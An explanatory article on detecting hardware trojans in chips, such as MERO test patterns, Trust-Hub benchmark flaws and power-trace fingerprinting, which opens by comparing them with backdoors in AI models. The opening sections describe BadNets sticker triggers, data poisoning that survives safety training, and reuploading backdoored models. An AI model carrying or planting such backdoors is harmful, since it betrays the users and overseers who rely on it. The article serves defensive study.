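# What hardware trojan detection teaches about verifying AI models trained by others

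## Hidden changes in chips and in AI models

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a computer chip. It usually has a trigger, the rare condition that activates the hidden behaviour, and a payload, what the change then does, such as leaking a secret key or disabling the chip. The threat arose because most companies that design chips no longer make them and instead send their designs to factories they do not control. AI models can have a similar flaw called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. Outsourcing creates this risk too, because many organisations run models that somebody else trained.

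Researchers noticed early that AI backdoors resemble hardware trojans, and they borrowed some terms for backdoors from chip security. But the two also differ, most of all in what a buyer can compare a suspect chip or model with.

### From a design to a finished chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised language. Software translates this description into logic gates (tiny circuits that each compute one simple operation) and then into a layout, a file that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Engineers also build in IP cores, ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms (Levine, 2020, *The Die is Cast*). A leading vendor's cores can end up in tens of billions of chips a year.

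The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from customers' designs. The foundry or a contractor turns the layout into masks, the stencils that pattern each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. Workers test the finished wafer, cut it into chips and ship them to a plant that seals each one in a protective package. After more tests, the chips go to factories that assemble electronics. According to *EVHA* (2022), a paper on inspecting chips by image, foundries attract most of the suspicion because few advanced ones exist, chip buyers regard the majority as untrusted, and a foundry receives the complete design.

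Specialists disagree about where along this route a trojan can enter. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists only three stages: design, the integration of bought-in blocks, and manufacturing. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey from the attacker's point of view, also includes the design software, testing and distribution. The difference is partly one of definition. Someone who swaps a genuine chip for a doctored one in transit inserts nothing into the genuine chip, but the buyer still ends up with a trojan. Such swaps are plausible. Levine recounts how the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked online vendors for military-grade chips under part numbers that did not exist. It received at least 40 offers, and a handful of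 the vendors supplied parts.

Rekhi and colleagues also rank the possible attackers by severity on a ten-point scale. A conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. These scores rank severity rather than measure it, but the reasoning behind them is sensible. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, while a manufacturer has to fit extra parts into a finished layout, where an inspector may find them.

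Researchers who inspect finished chips tend to suspect the factory. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house and could be tampered with at any later stage. The attacker could be an outsider who intercepts the layout file or a single foundry employee who can edit it. The assumption matters because checking a chip against its design will miss a trojan that was already in the design.

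### A trigger and a payload

Pan and Mishra, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, illustrate the idea with a trojan of four gates. Three of them form the trigger. Their combined output, $t$, is 0 almost all the time and becomes 1 only when a rare combination of signals occurs inside the chip. The payload is a single XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The attacker routes one of the chip's ordinary signals, $s$, through this gate together with $t$, so that the rest of the chip receives

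$$s' = s \oplus t.$$

While $t = 0$, the result equals $s$ and the chip works as designed. When $t = 1$, the result is the opposite of $s$. If $s$ were the bit that reports whether a password matched, the chip would now accept a wrong password.

Trojans vary a good deal around this pattern. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's early survey, *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), lists triggers that depend on a counter, an input pattern, the temperature or an outside signal. It also includes trojans with no trigger, such as a wire altered to fail early. A payload may change what the chip computes, slow it down, or transmit data to the attacker. In one example, King and colleagues modified a processor so that an attacker could log in with full privileges and no password. The change added less than 1% to the processor's logic.

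Ordinary test inputs almost never produce a well-chosen trigger condition. A buyer who finds a trojan cannot remove it with a software update, because the fault is in the silicon.

### From training data to a downloaded model

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before and computes a new list:

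$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The first list, $a_0$, is the input, such as the pixels of an image. The function $\phi$ is simple and fixed. The intermediate lists are the network's activations, which change with every input. The numbers in $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Strictly, the $b_i$ are "biases", but people usually count them as weights. For a given arrangement of layers, the weights determine everything the model does.

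A training program, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. It starts from random numbers, repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a large model takes so much data and computing power that relatively few organisations do it from scratch. The rest fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. Many of these models are open-weight, with weights that their developers publish in a repository such as Hugging Face, where others can download them, adapt them and upload the result.

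An attacker can get in at nearly every step. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a detection programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, describe several routes:

- Developers gather training data from more websites than anyone can check. Some large datasets refer to files on web domains whose registration can lapse, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later downloads contain. Very little bad data may be enough. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, tampering with 0.1% of a language model's initial training data produced effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals.
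- A contractor who trains the model has a free hand with both the data and the procedure.
- Somebody can download a respected model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload it again under a similar name.
- Anyone with write access to stored weights can edit them directly. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into private models on Hugging Face through weak separation between its customers.

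Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The sticker could be as simple as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean images. They then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, as a later user might, and the new model's accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture.

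The user in their scenario does run a test before accepting the model. The user measures its accuracy on examples kept back from training and accepts it if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*,$$

where $F_{\Theta}$ is the network with the weights $\Theta$ that the trainer returned, $D_{valid}$ is the set of held-back examples and $a^*$ is the accuracy the user demands. But reaching $a^*$ is the first thing the attacker aims for. A pass therefore tells the user that the model is competent and very little about whether it has a backdoor.

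### Malicious code and learned behaviour

People sometimes confuse two different dangers in a downloaded model. Microsoft explains in an account of its own backdoor research that a language model consists of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and that an attacker can tamper with either. An attacker who tampers with the code can hide ordinary malware in the model file, so that merely loading the file runs a harmful program on the user's computer. This is an old problem, and the familiar first defence is a malware scanner, which searches files for code that should not be there.

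A malware scanner cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights. The file contains only numbers, none of them malicious on its own, and the model performs the same multiplications and additions as a clean one. The harmful part is a learned association between a trigger, perhaps a phrase, and a response that the attacker chose.

An attacker can also hide behaviour in the network's architecture, which defines its layers and how they connect. Reese and colleagues set this aside as the easier problem, since most models use well-known published architectures and a buyer can check for differences from them.

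So far, real attackers seem to prefer the simple method. Reese and colleagues report that models with malicious code have turned up in public repositories, whereas hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They ran their programme's detectors on repository models and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but imperfect detectors can easily miss attacks, and Reese and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee.

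### What each buyer holds

The comparison with chips is nearly as old as the research on backdoors. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), which came out within months of *BadNets*, treats a trained network as an IP core that a system designer buys from a vendor. In its example, the designer of an access-control system buys a face-recognition network that the vendor has secretly trained to accept a spy's face as that of an authorised person. The designer has no picture of the spy to test with. Liu and colleagues compared this to a hardware trojan because in both cases the product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs but behaves very differently from a clean one under a rare condition.

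Other researchers have also worked on both chips and AI models. Garg, who co-wrote *BadNets*, also worked with Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues on *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, which addresses the risks of outsourced chip fabrication. Srivastava is an author of the NIST white paper, and Koushanfar, who co-wrote the 2010 survey of hardware trojans, contributed to the IARPA report.

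Liu and colleagues also saw where the parallel fails. A company that has a foundry make its own design knows what the chip should be. It holds a golden reference, which is a chip, layout or simulation that it trusts to be clean and can compare with the suspect chips. It can check a finished chip's layout against the design file, or compare the chip's measured behavior with a simulation. It can also establish that a few chips are clean, by testing them exhaustively or dismantling them, and use their measurements as the standard for the rest.

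Buyers who order standard parts from a catalogue rarely get the design. Even a company that designs its own chip may include IP cores bought from others, and Levine notes that there is no golden version to compare those with. In the chip world, the buyer of an IP core is in the position most like that of someone who downloads a model.

The model user's position is the reverse of the foundry customer's. The user of an open-weight model can read every weight exactly, without a microscope, but has no specification of what the weights should be. The developer never had one either, because the weights came out of training. A customer who can reach a model only over the internet cannot even read the weights. Digital signatures can show that a file is the one the developer released, but they cannot show that the developer's training was clean.

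Behaviour is a poor substitute for a design to check against, because models make errors even when nobody has tampered with them. A chip that computes a wrong sum is faulty or has been tampered with, but a classifier that misreads a sign may just be mediocre. Reese and colleagues found that confusion between bad training and deliberate tampering was a problem throughout their programme.

Another model can sometimes serve as the golden reference. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model that the user trusts, the original is a natural reference. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier in this case because the user can examine just the differences. Models trained from scratch are harder to check because two honest developers who start from different random numbers will end up with very different weights, even on the same data. Chip inspectors have a milder version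 of this problem in process variation, the small physical differences between chips made from one design, but those chips still vary around a specified design.

### Scoring a detector

Any detector can miss a tampered item or flag a clean one (a false positive). One defence in *Neural Trojans*, a filter that checked individual inputs, caught 99.8% of triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs, which at an office door would mean turning away about one authorised employee in eight.

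Most detectors output a suspicion score, and lowering the alarm threshold catches more tampering but raises more false alarms. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A buyer still has to pick a threshold, and where tampering is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector that caught every backdoored model with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 clean models for each bad one.

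## Testing finished chips by running them

The simplest way to check a finished chip is to run it. A tester applies a set of input values, called a test pattern, and compares the chip's outputs with the ones its design should give. A mismatch shows that the chip departs from its design, though the cause may be an ordinary fault. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), a paper on how researchers evaluate trojan detectors, points out that such a test never produces a false positive. Process variation also causes little trouble, because the outputs are 0s and 1s, unlike side-channel measurements such as power use. But a tester can notice a trojan only if it acts during the test.

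### Why factory tests miss trojans

Manufacturers already run every chip through tests like this, but they are looking for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0. Test-generation software starts from the netlist, the list of a design's gates and the connections between them. For each possible fault, it searches for an input pattern that would make the fault change an output. Engineers judge the tests by fault coverage, the share of possible faults that the patterns would expose.

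The software works from the clean netlist, which doesn't include a trojan's extra gates, so it never searches for a pattern that would activate them. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar conclude that even 100% coverage of every type of manufacturing fault guarantees nothing about trojans.

Trying every possible input is not a way out. Suppose a trigger fires only when a 64-bit input has one exact value. There are $2^{64}$ possible values, and a tester who applied a billion patterns a second would need

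$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.84 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 585\ \text{years}$$

to get through them all. This is not an extreme case. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, write that triggers often have odds of 1 in $2^{64}$. Each further bit doubles the time.

An attacker can also build the trigger from signals inside the circuit, and the tester does not know which. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) calculates that a small academic circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers if a trigger can combine up to four internal signals, and about 100 billion possible trojans if the payload's location can vary too. Even when a test fires the trigger, the payload's effect must still reach an output where the tester can see it, and other gates may block it on the way.

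### How MERO chooses its patterns

Nobody can test for every trojan, so Chakraborty and colleagues tried to raise the chance of triggering one. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation will probably build the trigger from signals that rarely take a particular value. A tester can find those signals by simulating the clean design. The tester does not know which of them the attacker combined, but test patterns that drive each one to its rare value many times should eventually produce the right combination.

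The method, MERO, works as follows:

1. Simulate the clean netlist with 100,000 random patterns and record how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. A signal counts as rare if it takes one of its values at most 20% of the time. This is a generous definition, and about a quarter of the signals in the circuits they studied met it.
2. Count how many rare signals each random pattern puts at their rare values, and sort the patterns with the highest counts first.
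3. Take the patterns in that order and flip their input bits one at a time. Keep a flip if it puts more signals at their rare values, ignoring signals that have already had enough hits.
4. Add the improved pattern to the test set if it helps at least one signal that still needs hits.
5. Stop when every rare signal has reached its rare value at least $N$ times. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used $N = 1000$, although on the two circuits they plotted, coverage stopped improving at around 200.

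The argument for repetition is a short calculation. Let a trigger combine $q$ signals, where signal $i$ takes its rare value with probability $p_i$ independently of the others. If $T$ patterns bring the first signal to its rare value $cN$ times, with $c \geq 1$, then $T = cN/p_1$. All $q$ signals coincide with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_q$, so the expected number of times the trigger fires is

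$$S = cN \prod_{i=2}^{q} p_i.$$

$S$ grows in proportion to $N$, which is the reason to use the method, but it shrinks with every signal the attacker adds to the trigger. With $N = 1000$, $c = 1$ and every $p_i$ at 0.2, a two-signal trigger should fire 200 times on average, a four-signal trigger 8 times, and an eight-signal trigger 0.013 times, so the tester would probably miss the eight-signal trigger. Signals in a real circuit are not independent, but Chakraborty and colleagues expected the same trend there and found it in simulation.

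They tried the method on eight standard academic circuits, all in simulation. For each circuit they drew up to 100,000 random trojans, threw out those whose trigger no input could produce, and measured two things. Trigger coverage is the share of triggers that fire during the test. Trojan coverage is the share whose effect also reaches a point where the tester can observe it. The averages were:

| Test patterns | Trigger coverage, two signals | Trigger coverage, four signals | Trojan coverage, four signals |
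|---|---|---|---|
| Factory fault tests | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 patterns, 85% fewer than the random sets. Their smaller size is the clearest benefit, because the gain in trigger coverage over random patterns is modest and uneven. MERO raised coverage of four-signal triggers from 48% to 80% on one circuit, but random patterns did better on two of the eight circuits. The factory tests did badly throughout, as expected, because they have a different purpose.

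Trojans with a counter, which act only after their condition has occurred a certain number of times, were harder to catch. On the circuit where MERO had helped most, its trigger coverage for two-signal conditions fell from 96% without a counter to 80% with a 32-state counter, while the coverage of random patterns fell from 94% to 49%.

### Wider triggers and larger circuits

MERO scaled poorly. Producing and checking the patterns took 13.5 hours per circuit on average, and almost two days for the slowest, although the circuits had only a few thousand signals each. *AdaTest* (2022), which proposes a rival method, criticizes MERO for long running times, low coverage of hard-to-trigger trojans, and searching only a small part of the possible inputs. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result in which MERO's trigger coverage on a simple processor was 0.2%.

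That result came from *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021), which replaced repetition with a more direct search for large groups of rare signals that a single input pattern can set to their rare values at once. Such a pattern activates every trigger built from signals in the group. Gohil and colleagues took up the idea and used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a program to assemble the groups. The program adds one signal at a time, and its reward grows faster than the size of the group. A solver then finds an input that sets all the signals in each group to their rare values. In the simple processor, which has about 23,500 gates, the program found a group of 53 signals, so one pattern covers all 292,825 triggers that combine any four of them.

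Gohil and colleagues placed 100 random trojans, each triggered by four signals, in each of their test circuits. On average across four circuits, their test patterns activated 96% of the triggers, compared with 28% for random patterns and 10% for patterns from a commercial test tool. On the processor, 1,304 of their patterns activated 97% of the triggers, while 25,000 random patterns activated none. Coverage also stayed about the same on the one circuit where they tried triggers with more signals.

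These percentages depend heavily on which trojans the researchers choose to simulate. On c2670, a circuit used in both experiments, random patterns fired 93% of the four-signal triggers in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations but only 10% in Gohil and colleagues'. The later team used about 5,300 patterns instead of 100,000 and set the threshold for a rare signal at 10% instead of 20%. Neither figure estimates the chance of catching a real attacker, who would not pick signals at random.

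A better search for rare signals would also not help find the trojan in the 64-bit example. Each input bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so none counts as rare, and a method that concentrates on rare signals would not target the one combination that activates the trojan. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that conventional tests will find any trojan built from more common signals. That is plausible for a trigger with four signals but false for one with 64.

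Both methods also need the clean netlist, and their results on circuits with memory assume that the tester can set and read the chip's internal memory cells directly. A company that had its own design manufactured can meet these conditions, unlike most buyers of catalogue parts. For processors, *COVERT* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to learn which internal events are rare in one open-source processor, then have language models write programs that should cause the same events in another. On two other open-source processors, which stood in for bought ones, the programs covered more than 80% of triggers based on the rarest 5% of events. The approach relies on the bought processor resembling one whose design is public.

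### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

No confirmed real attack has been available to study, so researchers have had to create trojans to test their detectors. Many use Trust-Hub, a public collection of 106 designs that contain trojans, most of which come with a clean version. Chakraborty's and Gohil's teams generated their own trojans, so flaws in Trust-Hub do not affect the figures above. Those flaws matter most for detectors that inspect a design file instead of running the chip, since these are often trained on Trust-Hub designs as well as tested on them.

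Krieg, in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023), examined 83 of the designs and judged only three to be effective trojans. To pass, a design had to meet four criteria: it works as specified, it does something malicious, it stays hidden during design and testing, and it survives the software that turns a circuit description into gates. The failures were of several kinds:

- Some trojans work only in simulation. One is meant to leak an encryption key after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in order. Once software had translated the description into gates, the trigger switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset.
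- Some triggers appear impossible to fire. Krieg used a solver to search for inputs that would activate them and failed in almost all cases.
- Other triggers fire so easily that a handful of ordinary tests would set them off.
- All the trojans in the circuits for AES, a standard encryption method, come with extra files, modules or connections that an engineer might notice at once. If the engineer left an added output unconnected, design software could delete the trojan as unused logic.
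- Fourteen designs for a serial port cannot send data even without the trojan.

Some of these criteria are strict. An extra file would reveal a trojan in a bought-in IP core, but it is irrelevant when a foundry alters the layout. Ten of the serial-port designs contain trojans that work and stay hidden, but the designs fail mainly because the circuit around the trojan is broken. Even without the strictest criterion, that a trojan stay hidden, Krieg's table would have only five effective trojans instead of three.

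The flaws can make published detection rates too high or too low. A trojan whose trigger is always on is easy to catch, while one whose trigger can never fire is harmless and can't be caught by running the circuit. Many of the gate-level designs share a wiring mistake that connects both inputs of one trigger gate to the same signal. A detector that learns from these designs may be learning to spot the mistake rather than the trojan. Krieg concludes that some researchers may have to repeat their experiments on improved benchmarks, but does not recalculate any published rates, so the size of the error is unknown.

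In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect of a different problem, overlap between training and test data. Trust-Hub often puts several trojans into copies of one host circuit. If a researcher pools all the gates and splits them at random into training and test sets, both sets contain gates from nearly the same circuit. In the four families with more than one copy, all but two of 46,628 clean gates had the same name as a gate in another copy.

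Xiao and colleagues tested two kinds of detector, changing only how they split the gates into training and test sets. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan) with recall (the share of trojan gates flagged) and has a maximum of 1. The detectors scored 0.914 and 0.946 with pooled gates, but only 0.460 and 0.464 when the researchers held back every copy of the host circuit under test from training. The researchers had only five families of circuits and warn against generalising, but the drop appeared in all five. Developers of AI backdoor detectors have run into a similar problem of overfitting to the test set.

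A detector can score poorly even with a pooled split. Whitten and colleagues, two of whom had worked on MERO, split Trust-Hub gates at random and used a detector with five simple measurements per gate. It flagged 104 gates, of which 50 belonged to trojans, and missed 22 other trojan gates. Detectors can also fail on larger designs. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) note that industrial chips can have millions of internal connections, far more than the public benchmarks. They placed trojan-like patterns in designs of that scale, and leading detectors based on graph learning failed to find them.

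Trust-Hub's maintainers do not appear to have published a reply to Krieg or a repaired collection. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues were still working around defects in the files. Some inputs were unconnected, and one design had to be left out because its duplicated wire names made the circuit ambiguous. Others have started on replacements. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) and its successor, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, mix clean and infected circuits without telling the tester which are which, because a real buyer wouldn't know either. The three detectors tested on the newer set misclassified a significant number of circuits.

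## Fingerprinting chips by their power use

Running a chip exposes a trojan only if the trojan acts, but even a dormant trojan uses power. Its gates leak a little current all the time, and the trigger gates switch whenever the signals they monitor change. A tester who measures power accurately enough could therefore find the trojan without guessing its trigger. Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of a chip's operation. Other side channels include heat, electromagnetic emission and path delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel through a chain of gates.

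UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a chip's power as

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} C V^2 + Q V\right) f N + I_{leak} V.$$

The first term is the power used by switching. It grows with the clock frequency $f$ and with $N$, the amount of switching in the circuit, while $C$ and $Q$ determine how much energy each switch takes at supply voltage $V$. The second term is the power lost to leakage, which depends on the number of gates and not on what they are doing. A dormant trojan adds to $I_{leak}$ and usually a little to $N$.

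Because of process variation, though, a tester who finds that one chip draws 1% more power than another has learned very little.

### Measuring a sample, then dismantling it

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed the procedure that much of the later work starts from:

1. Pick a few chips at random from a batch. Run a set of tests that exercises as much of the circuit as is practical, and record each chip's power use from moment to moment.
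2. Compute a fingerprint from these recordings. It consists of the typical power trace and a statistical description of how the sampled chips vary around it.
3. Take the sampled chips apart layer by layer and compare X-ray scans of each layer with the original masks. If the chips are clean, the fingerprint describes clean chips.
4. Run the same tests on the rest of the batch and reject any chip that departs from the fingerprint by more than process variation would explain.

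Dismantling a chip is expensive and destroys it, but fingerprinting requires a buyer to dismantle only a few. These sampled chips then serve as the golden reference for the rest.

Fingerprinting is useful mainly when some chips in a batch have a trojan and others don't. If a foundry changed the masks for the whole batch, the inspection in step 3 should find the trojan, and the fingerprint adds nothing. A trojan already in the design would pass the inspection, and the fingerprint would include its power use. In a review of the field, DSTO, then Australia's defence research agency, criticises side-channel methods mainly because they depend entirely on an authentic golden chip and fail if every chip has the trojan.

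It is unclear how often a batch would contain both clean and doctored chips. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, consider it unrealistic for an attacker to alter a single device during production, and assume that a trojan affects a whole production lot. But someone who swaps doctored chips into a shipment would create the mixture that Agrawal and colleagues' method needs.

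### Separating a trojan from process variation

A trojan that takes up 0.01% of a chip adds very roughly 0.01% to its power use. If the total power of clean chips varied by 2% in either direction, that variation would be 200 times the trojan's contribution, and at 7.5% it would be 750 times. Comparing total power therefore can't reveal the trojan. But a power trace contains thousands of readings, and process variation tends to raise or lower them together.

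Suppose a tester measures a chip's power at two moments, and a typical clean chip draws 100 units at the first and 200 at the second. Other clean chips draw proportionally more or less at both moments, giving pairs such as 95 and 190, or 105 and 210. If a trojan adds 1 unit to the typical chip at the first moment only, the readings become 101 and 200. Each reading is well within the normal range, but twice the first minus the second is now 2, when it would be 0 on any clean chip.

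The Karhunen-Loève expansion finds such combinations automatically. Let $x$ be a chip's trace and $\bar{x}$ the average trace of the clean chips. The tester calculates how strongly each pair of readings rises and falls together across the clean chips, and from this obtains a set of patterns $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The expansion then rewrites any trace as

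$$x = \bar{x} + \sum_i z_i e_i, \qquad z_i = e_i \cdot (x - \bar{x}).$$

Here $z_i$ measures how much of pattern $i$ the trace contains. Across clean chips the $z_i$ are uncorrelated, and each has its own variance $\lambda_i$. A few patterns, such as "the whole chip draws more", have a large $\lambda_i$ and account for most of the process variation. The tester looks for trojans in the remaining patterns, where clean chips hardly differ. A trojan that adds a signal $\tau$ to the trace shifts $z_i$ by $e_i \cdot \tau$, so it stands out if

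$$\frac{|e_i \cdot \tau|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

is large for some $i$. In other words, the trojan's signal can be small as long as it has a different shape from the variation between chips.

This works less well when the readings also vary independently of each other. In the example, if clean chips gave differences anywhere between −3 and 3, a difference of 2 would not be evidence of a trojan. The method also works less well with a small sample. Ten chips can reveal at most nine independent patterns of variation, so a tester could easily mistake a tenth, harmless pattern for a trojan.

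### Results in simulation

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated encryption circuits, including some for RSA, a widely used encryption method. One type of trojan counted clock cycles and disabled the chip when the count reached a set number. Another compared data inside the chip with a fixed value and corrupted the computation when they matched. In the RSA experiments, the trojans took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit's area. The researchers imitated process variation by making random changes to the library of standard gates, at levels of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%.

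Simply comparing the traces was inadequate, but using the Karhunen-Loève expansion made a large difference. According to UNM, Agrawal and colleagues showed that they could detect trojans about 0.1% to 0.01% of the chip's size. The result depended heavily on the variation. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), conclude that the method is useful when the trojan is relatively large and the variation relatively low, but that it can miss a small trojan in a complicated design where variation reaches ±7.5%. Other power methods have a similar limit. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) describes a related technique that also projects power traces onto such patterns, and predicts difficulty once the trojan is about 0.5% of the circuit or smaller.

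Manufacturing trends make this harder. As UNM points out, smaller transistors bring more process variation, and each component is a smaller share of the total on a chip that has more of them.

Jin and Makris responded by measuring delays along individual paths instead, because a trojan that is tiny compared with the chip may be large compared with one path through it. They simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with variation of ±7.5%, and recorded the delay at each of its 64 outputs under 163 test patterns, or 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they compressed the delays to three numbers, plotted 990 clean chips as points in three-dimensional space, and drew the tightest convex boundary around them. They considered a chip suspect if its point fell far outside at least one of the 64 boundaries.

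The method caught every chip with a trojan that altered a signal on its way through the circuit, although that trojan occupied only 0.13% of the area. It did much worse on a trojan almost six times as large, a counter that only read a signal. DSTO reports a 36% detection rate for this type. So for delay measurements, how a trojan connects to the circuit matters more than its size. The 100% detection rate calls for some caution, because all 990 clean chips were used to draw the boundaries, leaving none to measure false positives.

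### Noise and variation on real boards

Lecomte and colleagues object that Agrawal's team validated the method only in simulation and left out factors such as measurement noise. Agrawal's team offered a partial answer, that a tester can repeat a measurement and average the results. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 10,000 repetitions reduce it a hundredfold. This is sound in principle, provided the temperature and power supply hold steady during the measurements.

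Lecomte and colleagues' measurements suggest that noise is the smaller of the two problems. They used FPGAs, chips whose circuit a user can configure after manufacture, so they could add a trojan to a chip and remove it again. They spread 60 ring oscillators over the chip. These are small loops of gates that switch on and off continuously, at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. One cycle took about 6,667 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and individual readings scattered by 12 to 13 picoseconds. Averaging many readings reduced the error to about a quarter of a picosecond.

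They then switched on a block of up to 64 memory bits that stood in for an active trojan. Its activity changed the oscillators' cycle by less than 10 picoseconds. This change was far larger than the remaining measurement error, but the same oscillators' cycles differed by more than 500 picoseconds between two boards and by more than 200 within one board. Averaging repeated measurements of a single chip cannot remove those differences, because they are physical differences in the hardware rather than measurement error.

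More encouragingly, adding the block to the chip slowed the nearest oscillator by 150 picoseconds and the others by about 20, even with the block's clock off. The block's presence was easier to detect than its activity, though only from very close by.

An attacker can also exploit process variation. DSTO describes a design by Lin, Burleson and Paar for a trojan of fewer than 50 gates that leaks an encryption key through the chip's power use, below the noise level. They simulated it only with 8-bit keys, which are far shorter than real ones, and recovering a long key would take very many recordings. By contrast, most of the trojans in the fingerprinting experiments were not designed to defeat the detector.

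### Using one part of a chip to check another

Agrawal and colleagues use golden chips to establish what a clean chip's measurements should be and how much those measurements vary. Researchers who want to do without golden chips need another source for both.

One source is the chip itself. If process variation makes a whole chip draw more current, it should affect neighbouring parts similarly, and the ratio between them should stay about the same. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), built a detector on this idea. They divide a chip into regions and choose test patterns that keep one region busy while the others stay as quiet as possible. For regions $i$ and $j$, with measured currents $I_i$ and $I_j$, they compute

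$$S_{ij} = \frac{I_i - I_j}{I_i}.$$

To see why this helps, suppose that region $i$ has $n_i$ switching gates and that each draws about the same current $c$. The value of $c$ differs from chip to chip, but since $I_i \approx c\,n_i$,

$$S_{ij} \approx \frac{c\,n_i - c\,n_j}{c\,n_i} = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i},$$

and $c$ drops out. If an adder draws 100 units and a subtractor 80, $S$ is 0.2. On a chip that draws 20% more throughout, the currents are 120 and 96, and $S$ is still 0.2. A trojan that adds 2 units to the subtractor on the first chip changes $S$ to 0.18.

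Two kinds of variation do not cancel as completely. Individual gates differ at random, but these differences largely average out over a region, and 50 switching gates were enough for this in Du and colleagues' simulations. Gates can also vary gradually across the chip, so the method works best on adjacent regions.

The detector compares every region with every other and adds up the squared differences from the values for a clean chip:

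$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left(S_{ij}^{\,chip} - S_{ij}^{\,clean}\right)^2.$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the chip is suspect. The pair of regions that contributed most to $D$ shows roughly where the trojan is, and the tester can divide that area further and repeat the test. Du and colleagues chose their test patterns with MERO. Finding patterns is easier here because the trojan's gates only need to switch, and its payload doesn't have to reach an output.

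The simulations covered a 32-bit arithmetic unit and a digital filter, each with a trojan taking up less than 0.01% of its area, which would be fewer than ten transistors in a circuit of 100,000. The voltage at which transistors switch on varied by up to 20%. The detector caught 94.1% of the altered arithmetic units with 0.9% false positives, and 93.4% of the altered filters with 2.3% false positives. These rates are impressive for such small trojans, but the tester would still reject about 230 filters in a clean shipment of 10,000.

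Du and colleagues also measured real hardware, which few others had done. They configured ten FPGAs from one lot as a small processor and added a trojan to two of them. The method identified both chips and the region containing the trojan. This test was easier than the simulation, because the trojan made up 0.08% of the circuit, at least eight times the proportion in the simulation, and chips from one lot probably vary less than chips in general. The experiment was also very small, and two of the eight clean chips used to set the threshold were reused as the clean test cases, so it provides almost no evidence about false positives.

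Despite its name, self-referencing still needs a golden reference. Du and colleagues take the clean values and the threshold from known clean chips or from extensive simulation. Instead of requiring a close match between the suspect chip and the golden ones, they assume that nearby regions vary together and that the trojan does not add current to all of them in proportion.

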